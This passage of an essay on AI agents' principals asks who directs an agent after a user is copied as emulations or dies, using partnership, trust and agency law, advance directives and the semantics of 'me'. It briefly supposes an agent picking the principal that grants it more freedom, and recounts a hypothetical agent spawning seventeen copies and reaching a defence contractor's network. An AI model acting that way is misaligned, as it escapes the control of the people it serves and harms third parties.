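The purpose of Walker's argument also counts against giving every copy full authority. He wants to stop people from escaping their burdens by copying themselves, and by the same reasoning, nobody should gain power that way. His argument does support giving each emulation part of Mara's authority, but only on grounds of fairness. If both must answer for her debts, it would be harsh to deny them any of the savings from which she would have paid.

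### Rules for two principals

Suppose the emulations in case 3 disagree about the archive as well as the fund's shares. One wants to publish a private letter and the other wants to keep it secret. The outcome depends on how the agent combines their orders.

| Rule | Sell or hold? | Publish or keep secret? |
|---|---|---|
| Each can act alone | The agent sells everything | The agent publishes the letter |
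| Both must agree | The shares stay | The letter stays secret |
| A majority decides | A tie, so the shares stay | A tie, so the letter stays secret |
| Each controls half the property | The agent sells half | A secret cannot be halved |
| Each has a separate agent | One agent sells its half | One agent can publish its copy |

Letting each principal act alone favours whoever wants something done, because nobody can undo publication and reversing a sale costs money. It also favours an emulation running on a faster computer, which could send ten orders before the other has finished reading the first. Requiring agreement favours whoever wants nothing to change. Majority rule has the same effect when there are only two principals, because both must agree to form a majority.

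The law uses all of these rules. Under the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, an American model statute, two people who hold a power of attorney together may each act independently unless the document states otherwise. In England and Wales, people who hold a lasting power of attorney together must act together unless the document lets them act separately. Trustees of a private trust traditionally had to be unanimous. The Uniform Trust Code now lets a majority decide if the trustees cannot all agree, but two deadlocked trustees still have to go to court.

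The emulations resemble business partners more than trustees or attorneys, who manage other people's affairs, because the emulations would claim the fund as their own. Under the Revised Uniform Partnership Act, which most US states have adopted in some form, a majority of partners decides matters in the ordinary course of business, and anything else needs everyone's consent.

When two equal partners disagree, there is no majority, so courts have had to settle the dispute. In *National Biscuit Co. v. Stroud* (1959), one of two partners in a North Carolina grocery told a supplier that he would not be responsible for any more bread. The other partner ordered more, and the state's supreme court held the partnership liable for the bill. In *Summers v. Dooley* (1971), one of two partners in an Idaho rubbish-collection business hired a third worker over the other's objection and paid the worker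 with his own money. Idaho's supreme court refused to make the business reimburse the partner.

The two decisions are compatible. The North Carolina court protected an outsider who had filled a routine order, and the Idaho court decided which partner should bear the cost of acting without agreement. Both rules could apply to emulations. A brokerage firm could rely on either emulation's order for an ordinary sale, but the emulation that gave the order would have to compensate the other for any loss.

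Joint bank accounts usually let either holder withdraw money, though banks often require both signatures once they learn of a dispute. But a holder who can withdraw money doesn't necessarily own it. Under the Uniform Probate Code, the money in a joint account normally belongs to the living holders in proportion to what each put in. This rule can't divide the money between the emulations, because both remember making every deposit and the bank's records don't distinguish between them, so an equal split would be the natural substitute.

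Dividing the fund is better than any voting rule because each emulation can direct its own half without having to persuade the other. The judge in Cushing's fable first orders the two men to work together, and later decides that each was entitled to a third of the money, with the last third going to Dent's brother.

The archive needs a different rule, because publishing a secret at one emulation's request also exposes it for the other. Requiring both to agree before the agent publishes anything is safer, although it lets one emulation block a harmless request out of spite. Parfit once sketched, and rejected, a view of division that would justify this rule. On that view, the two resulting people together are the original, as three crowns together make up the Pope's crown, so an order from only one of them would not be a complete order from Mara.

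### Loyalty when the copies fall out

The Restatement (Third) of Agency lets two or more people appoint one agent for the same matter, and the agent owes loyalty to each. Serving two emulations from one scan can be hard even though they start with the same tastes and plans, because some of those plans are selfish. If each wants to keep the savings for itself, they disagree about the whole amount. In Cushing's fable, the two Horace Dents start fighting over one set of clothes almost at once because they want the same thing.

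Suppose the emulations have divided the fund, and each half includes shares in a small private company. The first emulation learns that the company is failing, tells the agent in confidence, and asks it to sell the first emulation's shares to the second. An agent loyal only to the first emulation would keep quiet, but one loyal only to the second would warn the buyer.

Under the Restatement, an agent who acts for both sides of a deal must treat both fairly, tell each that it also works for the other, and disclose the facts that would reasonably affect either's judgement. The agent would therefore have to tell the second emulation about the company. Lawyers who represent two clients in one matter face a similar rule. According to the American Bar Association's commentary on its model rules of conduct, a lawyer can almost never keep representing both clients if one wants to withhold relevant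 information from the other. An AI agent could tell both emulations on the day of the split that it won't keep anything one says about their shared property secret from the other.

A lawyer who cannot serve both clients has to stop representing at least one of them. If the agent is software, the operator can instead copy it and give each emulation its own. This removes most of the conflict, but the copy has every password the first agent held and everything the first one was told in confidence. The operator should therefore make the copy early, before either emulation has said much, and each emulation should then change its passwords, although both agents would still hold every secret in the archive.

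### When an emulation copies itself

Cushing's fable also raises the worst problem for this view. The brother's lawyer asks how anyone can know that the two men won't split again. An emulation could easily split repeatedly.

Suppose Mara is alive and shares control of the agent with one emulation of herself, and each has one vote. If they disagree about an order, they tie. If the emulation then copies itself once, Mara loses by two to one whenever the two emulations vote together against her. The second emulation's agreement isn't independent evidence that the order is wise, since it shares the first one's memories and mistakes.

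Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom raise the same problem for elections in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, because minds that can multiply quickly could overwhelm a system of one person, one vote. In *The Age of Em*, a book about a society of emulations, Robin Hanson imagines that all the copies of one human form a clan, which is the unit for finance, legal liability and political representation. If a clan's power is fixed, its members can't increase it by making more copies.

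An agent could apply a similar idea to the branches of Mara's history by dividing each branch's share when it splits. At the scan, Mara and the emulation get 1/2 each. When the emulation copies itself, the two resulting emulations get 1/4 each, and Mara keeps her 1/2. In the table below, every emulation copies itself in each round.

| Emulations running | Mara's power with one vote each | Mara's power with divided shares | Each emulation's share |
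|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 4 | 1/5 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| 1,024 | 1/1,025 | 1/2 | 1/2,048 |

The shares always add up to one, so no emulation can gain power by copying itself. The emulations together can only tie with Mara, so she can't lose a vote, but she needs at least one of them to agree with her to win.

Each share depends on what counts as a split. Suppose a technician starts the stored file twice. If the scan counts as the split, Mara keeps 1/2 and the two emulations get 1/4 each. If each start counts as a branch from Mara, all three get 1/3. The emulations could be exactly alike in both cases. The first method is better because Mara's share doesn't shrink each time someone runs the file.

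It doesn't protect her from repeated scans. Each new scan halves her remaining share, so after *n* scans she has (1/2)<sup>*n*</sup> of the original authority. Ten scans would leave her with 1/1,024, or about 0.1%. A single stolen scan would take half her authority, and a thief who controlled the emulations would control their half of her savings.

Partnership law suggests a remedy. Under the Revised Uniform Partnership Act, nobody becomes a partner without the consent of all the existing partners. A partner may transfer her right to profits, but the recipient gets only the money and no vote. If a similar rule applied to copies, a scan would create a new share of authority only if Mara had agreed to that, so a stolen emulation would get none. An emulation that has a share could divide it among its own copies without asking Mara, because her share would stay the same.

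The consent requirement solves the problem of theft, but it means that psychological continuity with Mara would no longer be enough for an emulation to share control. The emulation would share control because she agreed to it, which is close to letting her choose her successors in advance.

There must also be a rule for what happens to an emulation's share of authority when it is deleted. Suppose Mara has 1/2 and two emulations have 1/4 each. If the surviving emulation inherits the share, either one can double its power by deleting the other. If the share lapses, Mara goes from 1/2 of the total to 2/3 and can outvote the remaining emulation. The law already stops killers from inheriting from their victims, and a similar bar would help here if someone could find out who deleted the emulation. Letting each emulation name an heir outside the group would be safer.

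### Shared authority in the five cases

In case 1, Mara and the emulation are co-principals with half the authority each. On Monday she controls all her savings, and on Tuesday, after a harmless scan, she must get the emulation's approval to sell the shares or give up half of them. Lewis and Wiley can least easily avoid this result, because they treat the two continuers alike. Walker could give Mara priority because she keeps the old body, and the consent requirement would protect her if she had agreed only to the scan. Without an exception of this kind, the view gives a worse answer in this case than either the living-body rule or Nozick's.

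In case 2 the emulation is the only continuer and takes over the agent alone, as under Nozick's rule. The view does best in case 3, where it would settle the quarrel between the emulations by giving each half the fund. One sells, the other holds, and neither gains by showing that the other isn't really Mara. In both cases, however, the personal representative still has legal control of the money, so sharing authority over the agent wouldn't settle an emulation's quarrel with the estate.

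In case 4 nobody is left to share authority, so the estate takes over. The digital replica in case 5 falls below the cutoff here too, but the cutoff matters more on this view than on Nozick's. Under his rule, a lower cutoff might let in a poor imitation, but a better continuer would still beat it. On this view everything above the cutoff gets a share, and anyone with Mara's old messages could train another replica.

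## The principal names a successor in advance

Mara could make a designation, which is a principal's advance choice of who will hold authority over the agent after a stated event, such as a scan or a death. If she writes that her niece should direct the agent after she dies, the agent only has to establish that she wrote this, that she is dead, and that the woman giving the orders is her niece. It doesn't have to decide whether an emulation is Mara, because the niece doesn't claim to be her.

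Animalists, Nozick and Parfit disagree about who exists after a scan, but they can all accept that Mara had authority over the agent beforehand. On Lewis's theory, two people shared her body before the scan, and both signed the designation. If she named an emulation as her successor, it would have authority because she chose it, even if Olson is right that it is not her.

### Why authority can come apart from identity

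Thomas Reid, an eighteenth-century philosopher whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, called identity "the foundation of all rights and obligations, and of accountableness". If he was right, a designation is weak, because anyone who later turned out to be Mara would have a better claim than her niece. David Shoemaker (2016), in *The Stony Metaphysical Heart of Animalism*, rejects that assumption. (He is not the Sydney Shoemaker who denies that human animals think.)

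Shoemaker starts with responsibility. People are responsible only for their own actions, and philosophers usually assume that an action is yours only if you are identical with whoever performed it. He replies that owning an action is a relation between a person and an action, whereas identity is a relation that a thing has only to itself. Several people can own one action. If five people rob a bank, he thinks each owns the whole robbery, even the one waiting in the car, though none is identical with the gang. If someone splits in two, both resulting people can own what she did before the split.

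Ownership also depends on different things for different purposes. For responsibility, Shoemaker thinks it depends on whether the values and concerns behind the action have survived. For anticipation, a connected stream of awareness seems to be enough, so someone about to split could look forward to both lives. Property and family ties often depend on the body. If a brain injury completely changes a woman's personality, people still treat her as the owner of her car and the daughter of her parents.

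Shoemaker's hardest case is compensation. Johann suffers a brain injury that damages his motor skills and destroys his love of cats, which had guided his adult life. He then turns into Sebastian, who has a different personality and wants to be a comedian making fun of cats. If a surgeon repaired the damage, restoring the motor skills would compensate Sebastian, but restoring the love of cats would not, because it would ruin his act. If compensation required identity, Sebastian would both be and not be Johann. Shoemaker concludes that there can be many kinds of ownership but only one kind of numerical identity, and that neither identity nor Parfit's relation R explains all our practical concerns.

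In case 1, the emulation might be answerable for a promise that Mara made before the scan, while the living Mara keeps the house. But Shoemaker does not discuss authority over an agent, and his car example suggests that property stays with the body unless someone has chosen otherwise. Designation also assumes that a principal may hand her authority to someone else, as people do when they appoint a trustee. That assumption is much less controversial than any theory of identity, but it only lets Mara transfer what she had the right to give away.

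### A protocol for wills that carry themselves out

*Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (Hu and Long, August 2026) is a speculative design for a will that an AI agent would carry out indefinitely after the death of the person who wrote it. Visitors to the project's website can draft and rehearse a will, but nobody can activate one, and the project has not built an agent for anyone who has died. The agent would run on a blockchain, a record that many computers keep jointly so that no single party can alter it.

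1. An AI interviewer asks the user what the agent may say, spend and refuse, how long it should run and who may end it. The user can return weeks later to revise the answers, and can test the will in a simulation with, for example, a grieving relative or an impostor.
2. The will defines death. Hu and Long list cardiac, brain, legal and social death, and also "key" death, which presumably means losing the cryptographic key that proves who the user is.
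3. Anyone who believes the user has died may file a claim and put down a deposit. The will sets how much weight to give official registries, witnesses and the length of time since the user last checked in.
4. Other people then have a period in which to challenge the claim. The stronger the evidence, the shorter the period.
5. Any authenticated sign of life from the user defeats the claim, and the claimant loses the deposit. Guardians can suspend the process if the user is incapacitated but alive.
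6. If the claim succeeds, nobody can change the core of the will. The agent receives the user's money and starts work. It may move to newer AI models, but the will still binds it.

The interviewer also looks for contradictions, such as when a user forbids the agent to hold money but gives it duties that cost money. This would help Mara, whose original instruction was a single sentence.

An emulation could exploit the rule about signs of life. In case 2 it remembers Mara's passwords and might hold her key, so it could send a message that passes every check and defeats the claim that she has died. Whether that message is a sign of life from Mara depends on whether the emulation is Mara, and a designation should avoid that question. To do so, her definition of death would have to state that the death of her body is decisive and that messages from an emulation do not count as signs of life.

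Nobody replaces Mara as principal under this protocol, because the agent follows her text. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* draws the same distinction in medicine, where patients can name someone to decide for them or leave instructions about treatment. Hu and Fangting (2026) choose naming someone in *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, a companion project written as a fictional technical standard dated 2035. It requires every agent on a blockchain to have a human owner and a designated heir. If the heir does not claim the agent in time, the community votes for a steward, and if too few people vote, the agent passes to a collectively governed pool. Mara would need backups too, since her niece might die first.

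### What the first participants asked for

Hu and Long report four preliminary, qualitative observations from people who drafted wills on the site, but give no figures. The site may also encourage people to think of jobs for the agent, because it is presented as a service and its interviewer behaves like a consultant talking to a client.

One participant gave the agent a single task, to look after some social media photos forever and retouch the bad ones. "I don't want to look worse dead than I did alive," the participant said. Another, from a Chinese tradition of venerating ancestors, wanted the agent to bless the grandchildren every year at Qingming, the spring festival for tending graves. The grandchildren could send it cryptocurrency as an offering, which it would spend on its upkeep.

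Buddhist participants had to reconcile an agent that never stops with a doctrine of letting go. Some told it to keep giving to others so that its good deeds would benefit the participants in their later lives. Christian participants would let an agent speak about them but not as them, and gave it charitable duties. One asked whether an agent that kept making amends for past wrongs could change the participant's fate after death.

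These wishes are so specific that no default rule would have produced them, which is a good reason to ask people in advance. But all four observations are about what the agent should do, not who should take over if circumstances change. The participants were also imagining their deaths in a simulation, and nobody has seen how an agent would carry out such wishes after forty years of operation.

### When nobody can overrule the agent

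Once the imagined agent is running, no relative, court or company can rewrite its instructions. This protects the dead from executors who ignore their wishes and from companies that close accounts. Hu and Long leave open whether this is good, because human executors also correct instructions that turn out badly. Franz Kafka trusted his friend Max Brod to burn his manuscripts. Hu and Long write that a faithful agent "would have lit the fire", but Brod refused, and readers have *The Trial* as a result.

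Brod's refusal was good for literature, but it overrode Kafka's wishes about his own work. A medical need would make a clearer case for correction. Suppose Mara forbids the agent ever to release her letters, and thirty years later a relative with an unexplained illness needs the family medical history in them. A human archivist could copy out the two relevant paragraphs for the relative. Under the protocol, the living could only end the agent, through a process Mara had accepted in her will, such as a joint decision by her descendants or a court ruling. They would then lose its care of the archive as well.

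An agent's behaviour can also change while the will stays fixed. Hu and Fangting point out that a living principal fills the gaps in an agent's instructions and notices when its behaviour drifts. Hu and Long list a changing model combined with an unamendable will among their open problems. An agent running on a newer model might interpret "keep the letters private" more loosely than Mara intended, and nobody would have the authority to correct it.

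Mara would do better to give her niece a limited power to make exceptions and require a second person's agreement for anything irreversible. Two dishonest people could abuse that power, but a ban on all corrections would prevent even honest people from fixing an obvious mistake. The law would probably impose some limit anyway, as it does on trusts that last too long.

### A sample clause for Mara

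Mara might write the following.

1. While my body is alive, I alone instruct the agent. If I cannot make decisions, my sister instructs it for me.
2. After my body dies, my executor directs the agent's work on the fund until my estate closes. The fund's new owners then decide whether to keep the agent.
3. After my body dies, any authorised emulation of me directs the agent's work on the archive. If there are two or more, they direct it together, and the agent releases a private letter only if they all agree.
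4. If no authorised emulation is running 90 days after my death, my niece directs the work on the archive.
5. An emulation is authorised only if I agreed in writing to the scan and to the starting of that emulation.
6. No digital replica may instruct the agent.

The table below assumes that she authorised every emulation.

| Case | Who directs the work on the fund | Who directs the work on the archive |
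|---|---|---|
| 1. Mara lives and one emulation runs | Mara | Mara |
| 2. The scan destroys her brain and one emulation runs | Her executor | The emulation |
| 3. The scan destroys her brain and two emulations run | Her executor | Both emulations together |
| 4. Mara dies and nobody has copied her | Her executor | Her niece, after 90 days |
| 5. Mara dies and a digital replica claims to be her | Her executor | Her niece, after 90 days |

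Mara chose these results, and another user might reasonably choose others. Someone who expects to survive as an emulation could leave the emulation as much as the law allows.

The clause specifies whom the agent should obey, but it does not transfer any property. Mara's executor could overrule the emulation's decisions about the archive unless she had put it in a trust whose trustee respected those decisions. Estate law would also determine whether the clause is valid as part of a will.

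The clause leaves several practical questions open even if everyone wants to follow it. Nobody directs the work on the archive for the first 90 days in cases 4 and 5. An authorised emulation might start on day 91, after the niece has taken over. If an emulation crashes and an operator restarts it from a backup, it is unclear whether Mara's consent covers the restarted version. A future replica might combine her messages with a partial brain scan and fit neither definition. The clause also does not address a brain that became artificial one neuron at a time and outlived her body without any scan.

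### Events Mara did not foresee

Suppose Mara had written only "my niece takes over when I die" and had never thought about emulations. In case 2, the agent would have to decide whether she meant to exclude an emulation. In *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1986) considers a similar problem about patients who can no longer make medical decisions. He defends "precedent autonomy", a person's right to have others respect the decisions she made when she was competent. But he thinks it applies only if she actually made a decision with the present circumstances in mind. A guess about what would best fit her character doesn't count, because someone else would then be shaping her life.

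The standard legal approach to such patients allows more guesswork. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if no directive covers the situation, a surrogate should try to work out what the patient would have decided. The surrogate considers the patient's interests more generally only if there is too little evidence to do this.

When Mara's designation doesn't settle who the principal is, the agent should turn to the person she named to resolve doubts, or to her personal representative if she named nobody. With decades of her letters, the agent could reconstruct her wishes in detail, but it would then be choosing its own principal. It might favour the candidate likely to give it more freedom, or it might misjudge her wishes, and Mara would no longer be alive to correct it.

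### When an earlier self can bind a later one

A later self might also reject a choice that Mara did make. Doctors face this problem when a patient with dementia has signed an advance directive. For example, a woman who is proud of her intellect might refuse, in writing, any treatment that would prolong her life with dementia. Years later, she has dementia and no longer cares about her intellect, but she enjoys gardening and music and wants to live.

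Dworkin argues that respect for her autonomy requires doctors to follow the directive. On his view, the right to make your own decisions protects your ability to shape your whole life according to your values, including the part you will live after losing that ability. He admits that this view is austere and that doctors might have other reasons, such as humanity, to treat her. In later work, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he distinguishes interests in having good experiences from interests in having what you value come about. A sailor who loved his wooden boat has an interest of the second kind, so it makes sense to preserve the boat for his sake even after he dies. Mara's interest in her archive is similar.

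Rebecca Dresser (1995), in *Dworkin on Dementia*, replied that doctors should sometimes disregard directives to hasten death if patients can still enjoy their lives. In *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives* (2018), she cites research showing that people often overestimate how much illness or injury will reduce their well-being. Patients adapt, and many forget the values behind their directives. She had argued in 1986 that a decision made today can affect only the patient's present and future, so there is no use in serving interests the patient no longer has.

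Dworkin thinks a person's later choice overrides an earlier one if the person is still competent. He imagines a Jehovah's Witness who has stated in a formal document that he should not be given a blood transfusion, even if he later asks for one. If he pleads for one while competent, doctors should give it to him, because he is still in charge of his life and has changed his mind. If he pleads for one while deranged by an accident, they should follow the document.

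An accurate emulation would be more like the competent Witness than the patient with dementia, because it could remember signing the clause and explain why it now disagrees. If the emulation is Mara, it can revoke her choice under Dworkin's argument. If it is someone else, her choice has no power over it under that argument, because Dworkin assumes that the earlier and later patient are the same person. The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, whom the encyclopedia also discusses, hold that an earlier self may not take over the affairs of a different individual who is a person. Mara therefore cannot use a designation to decide how the emulation lives, for example by making it tend the archive forever.

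The fund and the letters are different, because they were Mara's. An emulation has the same right to revoke her choice of successor as she had, but only if it is Mara. A designation lets the agent find a successor without deciding whether an emulation is Mara, but the agent must decide that if an emulation wants to revoke the designation.

Mara could add that no emulation may revoke it. If she survives as an emulation, she would be trying to bind her own competent later self, as the Witness did, and Dworkin's argument would count against enforcing the ban. The ban is easier to justify when other people have relied on her choice. For example, her niece might have given up a job to run the archive, or friends might have contributed letters on the understanding that they would stay private. People already bind their later selves to others when they make gifts and sign contracts.

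Dresser's worry about prediction applies even more strongly to emulation. She recommends that people planning for dementia learn from the experiences of those who live with it, but nobody has ever lived as an emulation, so Mara would know very little about what hers might need or want. Mara could allow for this by giving an authorised emulation a year to ask her niece and executor for changes.

### One copy or all of them

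In case 1, the clause allows only the living Mara to revoke the designation. The emulation may object that it remembers signing too. But it also remembers accepting these terms while thinking it might wake up as the emulation, which makes them fairer than terms a stranger imposed.

Case 3 is harder because Mara's body is dead and the two emulations have equal claims. Suppose one wants to revoke the designation and put a museum in charge of the archive, while the other wants to keep it. If one emulation can revoke it alone, each additional copy makes Mara's choice less secure. With ten copies, each with an independent one-in-ten chance of wanting to revoke, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 65%. If all ten must agree, the chance of revocation is 0.1<sup>10</sup>, or one in ten billion. Real copies would share many of their reasons, which would bring the two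 figures closer together, but the choice of rule would still matter a lot.

The rule can depend on what the emulation wants to do. Either emulation should be able to give up its own role, since nobody should have to run an archive. Either can already block the release of a letter under the third term. Putting someone new in charge takes the role away from the other emulation, so both should have to agree. Mara could therefore add a seventh term:

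7. I can change these terms while I am alive and able to decide. After that, any authorised emulation may resign, but the emulations can replace my choice of successor only if all those I authorised agree. If one has stopped running, my niece decides in its place.

The last sentence stops an emulation from getting its way by deleting the one that disagrees. It also gives the niece a deciding vote in a dispute that might end with her running the archive, so Mara might prefer to name someone with nothing to gain.

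## Whether an instruction names a person, an account or a purpose

Mara's instruction was "Manage the fund and the archive for me." The five views differ partly because they rest on different readings of "me." Under the living-body and closest-continuer rules, it names one individual, but the two rules differ on who that is after a scan. Under the shared-authority view, it covers everyone who continues her. Under estate law or a designation, the person who fills the position she has left doesn't have to be her. The word "me" may also hardly matter, if Mara wanted a job done and would have accepted anyone who kept it going.

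### A word's rule and what it refers to

Philosophers call "I", "here" and "today" indexicals because what they refer to changes with the occasion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indexicals* gives the example of Mary and John, who each say "I am a philosopher". The sentence means the same thing both times, but Mary may be right and John wrong.

The philosopher David Kaplan explained this by distinguishing two kinds of meaning. A word's *character* is the rule for using it, which people learn when they learn the language. Its *content* is what the rule yields on a particular occasion. In *On the Logic of Demonstratives*, Kaplan represents the character of "I" as a function that takes a context and returns the person speaking in it. The function returns Mary when Mary is speaking and John when John is, and "me" follows the same rule.

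"I" refers to the speaker, whatever she wants and even if she points at someone else. ("You" is less clear, because it partly depends on whom the speaker means to address.) Mara therefore couldn't have used "me" to mean her niece, however much she wanted her niece to benefit.

The distinction matters for an AI agent because it stores the sentence and goes back to it for years. It could store the content by working out on the first day that "me" is Mara and recording that. Or it could store the character by keeping the word "me" and applying the rule again whenever someone starts a session, in which case "me" is whoever is typing. Similarly, a spreadsheet cell can hold either the date on which someone typed it or a formula that fetches today's date each time the file opens.

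The agent's own notes raise the same problem. Suppose it writes, "My user has agreed to publish the letters from the 1980s." If Mara's niece later takes over the account, "my user" will refer to the niece, who has not agreed to this. A note that used Mara's name would still be true.

### Why "me" stays with Mara

Saul Kripke introduced the idea of a rigid designator, an expression that refers to the same thing in every possible situation in which that thing exists. "The person who invented bifocals" is not rigid, because someone else might have invented them. Kaplan held that indexicals such as "I" are rigid. If Mara says "I might have been a dentist", she is imagining a different career for herself, not a different person speaking. "The holder of this account" is not rigid, because Mara's sister might have opened the account instead.

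Kripke's definition is about possible situations rather than times, but a similar contrast applies over time. If the account passes to someone else, "me" in Mara's instruction still refers to Mara, while "the holder of this account" refers to the new holder.

People seem able to refer to the dead, although Kripke, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rigid Designators*, says that a rigid designator has no referent in a situation where its object doesn't exist. In *On Detonating*, Radulescu (2025) thinks he could use "you" in a letter to his great-great-grandparents, who died before he was born, to refer to one of them. "Me" could likewise still refer to Mara after her death, but the agent could not take orders from her. Strictly, "for me" specifies whom the work should benefit. Mara's authority came from her right to give the instruction, and someone else could later hold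 that authority while the agent still served her wishes.

Rigidity keeps "me" referring to Mara, but it doesn't determine whether an emulation is Mara. Olson and Nozick could both accept everything Kripke says about reference and still disagree about case 2. On Lewis's theory, if Mara later splits, "me" didn't refer to just one person even when she wrote it.

Kaplan also invented a term, "dthat", that combines the two kinds of expression. "Dthat[the holder of this account]" uses the description once, to find a person, and then refers directly to that person. A company could treat an account this way, using the sign-up to establish that its customer is Mara and then continuing to serve Mara even if someone else got her password.

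### Reusing an old instruction

Mara's instruction is a stored message, and the rules for indexicals are less clear when people write and read a message at different times. Radulescu gives the example of a note that reads "I'll be back at noon". Several colleagues could use the same note on different days, and "I" would refer to a different person each time. He also describes a recording to be played after the speaker's death, in which "today" refers to the day people hear it.

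Radulescu proposes that such words have "detonation conditions" and acquire a referent only when those conditions are met. "You" on a postcard refers to the intended recipient, even if a neighbour reads it first. In an example from the philosopher Andy Egan, "you" on a billboard that reads "Jesus loves you" refers to each person who reads it.

A developer's rule that an agent should follow "the user's" instructions applies to whoever is using the agent. The "me" in Mara's instruction refers only to Mara, regardless of who opens the file. If the emulation in case 2 merely finds the old instruction, "me" still refers to the woman who wrote it.

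The emulation could also tell the agent, "Carry on with that instruction." It would then be reusing Mara's sentence as the colleagues reuse the note, and "me" would refer to the emulation. The stored text would not change, so an agent could easily change principals without noticing. The agent should treat the emulation's message as a new order and check whether the emulation had the right to give it.

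Mara might have wanted "me" to mean "whoever is signed in". Radulescu believes that a speaker's intentions determine the detonation conditions, though he doesn't defend that claim in the article. He also thinks speakers normally choose from conditions that other speakers of the language would recognise, and "whoever is signed in" isn't an established option for "me". *Shifty Characters* argues that the rules for "I", "here" and "now" already change when people use certain recording technologies. Instructions to long-running agents might develop their own rule too, but for now the ordinary meaning favours Mara.

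### Three readings of the same sentence

On the individual reading, the agent answers to the person who spoke. On the role reading, it answers to whoever now holds the position of user. On the purpose reading, it pursues what Mara was trying to achieve, and an order counts only if it serves that aim.

A purpose can't give orders, so the third reading needs a steward to interpret the purpose and direct the agent. A court can appoint someone to do a similar job under a trust for a purpose. Suppose Mara's purpose was to preserve the archive with money from the fund, and a court has appointed a librarian as steward.

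In case 1, the emulation has changed the account's password, and Mara has decided to burn the archive. In cases 2 and 4, Mara's brother found her unlocked phone and changed the password before anyone else could sign in.

| Reading | Case 1: Mara lives and an emulation runs | Case 2: the scan destroys her brain and an emulation runs | Case 4: Mara dies and leaves a will |
|---|---|---|---|
| The individual who spoke | Mara | The emulation, if it is Mara | Nobody, until the law supplies her executor |
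| Whoever holds the user role | The emulation | Her brother | Her brother |
| The purpose she wanted served | The librarian | The librarian | The librarian |

The individual reading gives the best answer in case 1, where it is hard to believe that a living woman has lost control of her savings because someone else changed a password. In case 2, its answer depends on a theory of identity. If the emulation isn't Mara, the instruction no longer names anyone who can direct the agent, and the law has to determine who can, as it does in case 4.

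The purpose reading is the only one of the three that lets the agent keep following Mara's instruction after her death without a new user. It suits the archive better than the fund. Someone may want her letters to survive for their own sake, but Mara could have meant the fund to pay for the archive, support her in old age or leave her niece some money. The second purpose ends when she dies. Her wording fits all three purposes, so whoever chooses between them has a great deal of power over her property.

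The purpose reading also makes it harder for Mara to change her mind. In case 1, the librarian could stop her from burning her own letters because the plan conflicts with what she wanted when she wrote the instruction. People sometimes bind themselves this way, for example with an irrevocable trust, but they normally have to do so explicitly. An eight-word instruction to software is poor evidence that Mara meant to give up control.

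### Accounts, keys and tokens

In practice, software mostly follows the role reading. The user is whoever presents the right credentials, such as a password, a cryptographic key or an access token. An access token is data that lets a program do certain things in an account without the password. Under OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard, a service checks that the token is valid and covers the requested action, but not whether the person who approved the token is still alive.

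In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) regard it as an advantage that account systems can ignore personal identity. They give the example of Slack, a workplace messaging service. When someone logs in as "Clara", Slack verifies her token, whether or not she is psychologically continuous with yesterday's Clara. If a thief takes her laptop, the IT department can revoke that token without affecting anyone else's access.

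Under the proposal, similar credentials would control AI agents. A main agent with a master key could give one helper permission to view network settings but not change them, and another permission to spend up to $100. A bank would check only whether the helper's token covered the payment. It wouldn't need to know whether the helper was the same agent that had written to it the day before.

Developers' published rules for AI models also define users by role. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models lists three kinds of principal: Anthropic, operators (typically businesses building products on Claude) and users. Whether someone counts as an operator or a user depends on their role in the conversation, not on what kind of entity they are. OpenAI's Model Spec similarly ranks instructions partly by whether they arrive as a system, developer or user message. Defining users by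 role is sensible for conversations, because a model often can't tell who is typing. But it also means that an emulation typing in Mara's session would have the user's role, whether or not it was Mara.

A role can continue when someone else takes it over. When a company's treasurer retires, the company can transfer her account to her successor, and the agent can keep paying invoices. If Mara's provider gave her executor control of her account, the agent could also continue, without anyone deciding whether Mara still existed.

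The same feature helps a thief. If the user is simply whoever controls the account, then someone who seizes the account becomes the user, and Mara is an outsider trying to get in. The emulation in case 1 wouldn't even need to steal anything, because it remembers her password. (A key that several claimants can copy is also poor proof of who any of them is.)

A defender of the role reading could reply that stolen access is invalid and that the provider should revoke it. But calling the access stolen assumes that the account rightfully belongs to someone other than its present holder. The Slack example works because Clara's employer knows who she is independently of her token, and her colleagues would recognise her if she reported the theft. Mara's personal account involves no employer who could identify her, so the provider would have to check something beyond the credentials, such as a passport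 or a court order. It would then be using the individual reading or a legal rule about who should hold the role.

Credentials therefore work better as evidence of who the user is than as a definition of the user. They are good evidence when nobody disputes the account, and an agent that required a passport before every trade would be impractical. The agent could keep two records, one naming the person it works for and one listing who may currently give it orders. Changing the password would then not affect the first record, and a provider could correct the second without rewriting Mara's instruction.

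### Tracing an agent's actions to a human

Arbel and colleagues use "thin identification" to mean connecting every action an AI takes to a human principal. They compare it to the "know your customer" rules that require banks to check who their clients are. Their opening story, set in 2030, shows why it could be difficult. A user lets an AI agent improve a slow internet connection, and the agent starts seventeen copies of itself and consults several other companies' systems. Three months later, two FBI agents arrive because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. The records mention an AI agent that nobody claims, and some of the other AI agents no longer exist.

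One proposal is a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which AIs would run and identifiable humans would own. Each of its actions would carry a digital certificate, so an investigator could trace an action through the chain of tokens to the company and then to its owners. Courts could base responsibility on who held and delegated the keys, "not on contested theories of psychological continuity".

This avoids some hard questions about which AI is which, but the chain ends with a human, and the same questions can arise about that human. The proposal works most simply if the ownership register names one living person whom a court can find. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that a principal may be dead, abroad or unable to pay, and give this as one reason why the law should also be able to penalise AI agents directly, for example by taking assets from companies the agents run. That might compensate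 a victim, but it wouldn't settle whom Mara's agent should obey.

If Mara had put her fund and her agent into an A-corp, the company could continue after her death in case 4, as an ordinary corporation does, and her ownership would pass through her estate. This is better than a personal account that might end with her. But under the proposal, a change of owner takes effect only when someone records it publicly. Until her executor did so, investigators tracing any trade would still be led to Mara.

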